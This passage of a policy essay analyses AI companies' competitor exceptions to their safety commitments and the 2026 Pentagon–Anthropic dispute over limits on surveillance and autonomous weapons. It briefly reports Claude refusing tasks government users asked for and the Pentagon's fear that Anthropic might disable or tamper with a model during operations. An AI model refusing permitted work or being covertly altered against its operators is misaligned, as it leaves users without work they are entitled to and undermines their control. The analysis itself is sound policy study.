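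Taken literally, this promise has no exception for competitors. Amodei made a similar promise when he wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Both statements are stronger than the companies' formal policies, and neither specifies a test or who would apply it. A sceptic can fairly ask whether OpenAI would keep its promise if a rival was about to build superintelligence without safeguards. Its 2025 framework lets it lower some safeguards in that situation, while the new statement suggests it would refuse to go ahead.

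A common limit would also need some way to deal with companies that rejected it. Amodei's legislative proposals would let the American government block both the release and the internal training of models that posed an unacceptable risk. An American company could then no longer cite an American rival as a reason for an exception, because the government could restrain both, but companies could still cite Chinese rivals.

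### What a drafter should require

Drafters should describe the danger that would justify an exception before they describe the rival's behaviour. "A competitor has no equivalent safeguards" describes a careless company but doesn't specify how many people the company is putting at risk. Anthropic's 2024 footnote was better because it also required a serious risk for the world. Google DeepMind's clause requires no danger, so an executive could use it simply because a competitor had declined to sign an agreement.

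An exception for competitors should state who has to prove what. If a company may lower its safeguards unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are safe, it gains more freedom by learning less about them. The company should instead have to show that the danger exists, using evidence that someone outside the company has checked. Readers can check a policy for this mistake by asking what it allows when nobody knows whether the rivals are safe.

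Next, the company should have to explain how lowering a particular safeguard would reduce the danger. The 2023 clause came closest to this, since it applied only where AI could help stop the catastrophe. A clause based only on the company adding little risk gives no reason to think the exception would do any good.

No company's clause makes the exception a last resort, though METR's original proposal did. The omission is clearest in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which has the company press the government for regulation only after it has lowered its safeguards. Before lowering them, the company should have to ask for government action, offer its safety methods to the rival and consider keeping the model for internal use. If it then lowers them anyway, it should list what it tried.

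International law denies the emergency exception to states that helped cause the emergency. No AI company has copied this condition, which might rule out every leading developer if applied strictly. A more workable version would deny the exception to a company that had not prepared to pause. In 2023, Anthropic promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford to pause. By October 2024, it had replaced this with a promise to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about pauses. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, and investors who were never told to expect a pause will be hard to persuade when one is needed.

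Companies should announce changes to their safety policies early enough for people to object. Anthropic's 2024 policy required it to publish amendments before they took effect, but its current policy also allows same-day publication. Short notice matters even for small amendments. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. Its argument was that few employees could steal a model and the main danger lay elsewhere, but outsiders had hardly any time to question this. Publicity is also weak when a policy puts an important exception in a footnote, and this is the easiest sign to spot.

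A company should not be the only judge of its own emergency. A policy that promises only to "consult", "brief" or "seek feedback" usually gives nobody outside the company the power to say no. Anthropic's requirement that its Trust approve some decisions is an improvement, because the trustees can refuse. But they are part of the company's governance and rely heavily on its staff for information. A regulator would be better. Until there is one, a company could let an independent evaluator delay its use of the exception for, say, 30 days.

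Finally, the exception needs an end date. None of the six clauses in the table has one, whereas a state's plea of necessity expires when the emergency ends. Without an end date, the lower safeguards become normal, and rivals can cite them to justify lowering their own. The drafter could make each use of the exception lapse after 90 days unless the outside judge renewed it on fresh evidence. If the rival had fixed its safeguards by then, or had turned out to be further behind than feared, the company would have to restore its own safeguards.

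## Judging a military emergency claimed against limits on AI use

A competitor exception lets a developer loosen its own limits. In the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, however, the government demanded that the company give up limits it wanted to keep, citing the dangers of war.

### From the demand to the courts

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the military ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses targets and attacks them without a human decision. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

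On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the following day.

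The Pentagon issued formal designations on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also rejected Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government admitted had no basis in law. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

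The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

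### The imagined missile

In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). An Anthropic spokesman called this account "patently false" and said every version of the contract the company proposed would have let Claude support missile defence.

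The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a defence official's version, which involved an intercontinental missile and put the meeting in January. In a court declaration, Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. Both sides may be describing the same conversation. Anthropic may have offered to consider further exceptions as they came up, and officials may have taken that as a demand for a veto.

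Like the ticking bomb, the missile question assumes that the attack is real, that Claude can stop it and that there is no time to discuss it. Most people would say that the military should use Claude in that case, and Anthropic says so too. The example therefore can't settle a dispute about other things the military might want to do with Claude.

Some of those uses were still plans. The Republic reports that Michael traced the dispute to a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's future missile defence programme. He said he needed a "reliable, steady partner" as the military gave more autonomy to swarms of drones and other machines to compete with China.

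### Whether there was an emergency

The government's best point about imminence is that a missile attack leaves only minutes to act, so the military has to decide beforehand what it may do. This is a reason to settle the rules for missile defence, but it has no bearing on the surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in a statement quoted by DW that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits were not stopping the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do at the time.

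On 9 January, seven weeks before the Iran war began, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording in all the Pentagon's AI contracts, so the war did not prompt the demand either. The closest thing to a real case also came in January, when an Anthropic employee asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's part in the American raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to Albergotti, a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed any concern.

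Dropping the two limits would also have done little to reduce the danger Michael described. In a memo of 2 March, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic told the California court that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government then said its real worry was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin pointed out that, by this reasoning, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation.

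The government has a better point about refusals. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and the D.C. Circuit majority noted that this had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. A refusal in the middle of a battle could get people killed. But the incident the government cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

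Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If so, allowing that use might get the wrong people killed without stopping any attack. The Pentagon can fairly answer that it knows more about weapons than Anthropic and should judge their reliability itself. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the military is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

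The claim of last resort is the weakest part of the government's case. The government could have accepted an exception for missile defence, or bought AI from another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Switching would have taken time, because Claude was then one of the few models available on classified systems. But the designation also required the Pentagon to replace Claude, so it did not avoid the delay.

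Both laws allow a designation only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Lin found that Hegseth had repeated this phrase without discussing any such measures. The government argued that ordinary contract powers would not adequately deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo and that existing procurement rules seemed to cover it.

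The threat to use the Defense Production Act is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. A supplier can be both indispensable and dangerous, and *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising that they depended heavily on Anthropic and risked losing access. That was a good reason to find a second supplier quickly, but it doesn't easily explain why a government that expected Anthropic to poison its software would consider forcing the company to keep supplying it.

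### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A Pentagon official told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". Their best argument applies even without an emergency. Elected leaders answer to voters for how the country fights, and they see intelligence that a software company does not. If every supplier set its own conditions, a commander would have to remember which tools he could use for which operation. Another company's conditions might also reflect much worse values than Anthropic's.

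Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic agrees that operational decisions are "the role of the military", and says its two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

The best reply is that a standing demand for unlimited use is not a response to an emergency. An emergency argument has to identify a threat, and the permission it gives should end when the threat does. The "all lawful uses" clause names no threat and has no end date, so it applies even when there is no attack, and officials would never have to show Anthropic or anyone else that an emergency existed.

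The word "lawful" offers less protection than it seems to, because the government's own lawyers usually interpret the law first, often in secret. In 2002 they advised that interrogators could lawfully do things that most people would call torture. Existing law may also permit too much, because Congress did not write the surveillance laws with AI's ability to combine data in mind. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's argument that AI can assemble location records, browsing history and other individually harmless data into a detailed picture of any American's life.

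Refusing to sell something is also different from having a veto. A company that states its limits before signing a contract leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, but one that turns off a system during a battle does not. The difference matters less when there are few other suppliers. In February 2026 Anthropic had real leverage over the military, even though voters had not given it that power.

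Congress could settle the question better than either Hegseth or Amodei because it is elected, can hear from both the military and the engineers, and can write an exception for missile defence without permitting everything else. Until it acts, the argument that elected authorities should decide supports the government's right to choose another supplier, but not a right to punish one for refusing.

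### How the judges treated urgency

The law behind the Washington case normally requires the Pentagon to notify a company and let it respond before excluding it. But the Secretary may delay both steps if "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority". Hegseth used the faster procedure, so the judges had to consider a second claim of emergency, used to justify acting before hearing from Anthropic.

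In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges included what counts as an urgent interest among the case's "novel and difficult questions" and left it undecided. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict". This was reasonable for a temporary decision, since a mistake in wartime could do worse than financial harm. But the war that counted in the government's favor had begun after its ultimatum expired.

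Lin found no evidence of urgency. She accepted that the government can sometimes act first and hold a hearing later, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so fear about future versions did not justify skipping the hearing. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." She concluded that there was no evidence the government's actions would avert "any specific articulable risk to national security".

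In June the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. In September the appeals court's majority sided with the Pentagon. It found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk, and held that the process was fair because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision.

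The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government did not have to show in Washington that Anthropic was hostile. The judges also interpreted the events differently. The majority thought a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the use in question.

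Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when the law's legislative history points to different threats. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

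The urgency clause is better designed than most emergency exceptions because the government must still hear from the company afterwards. But the Pentagon gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove Claude. If it had first given Anthropic 30 days to respond and kept the same deadline, it would still have had about five months to replace the software. The government could reply that contractors would have kept building Claude into military systems during those 30 days, but a temporary halt to new installations would have prevented that.
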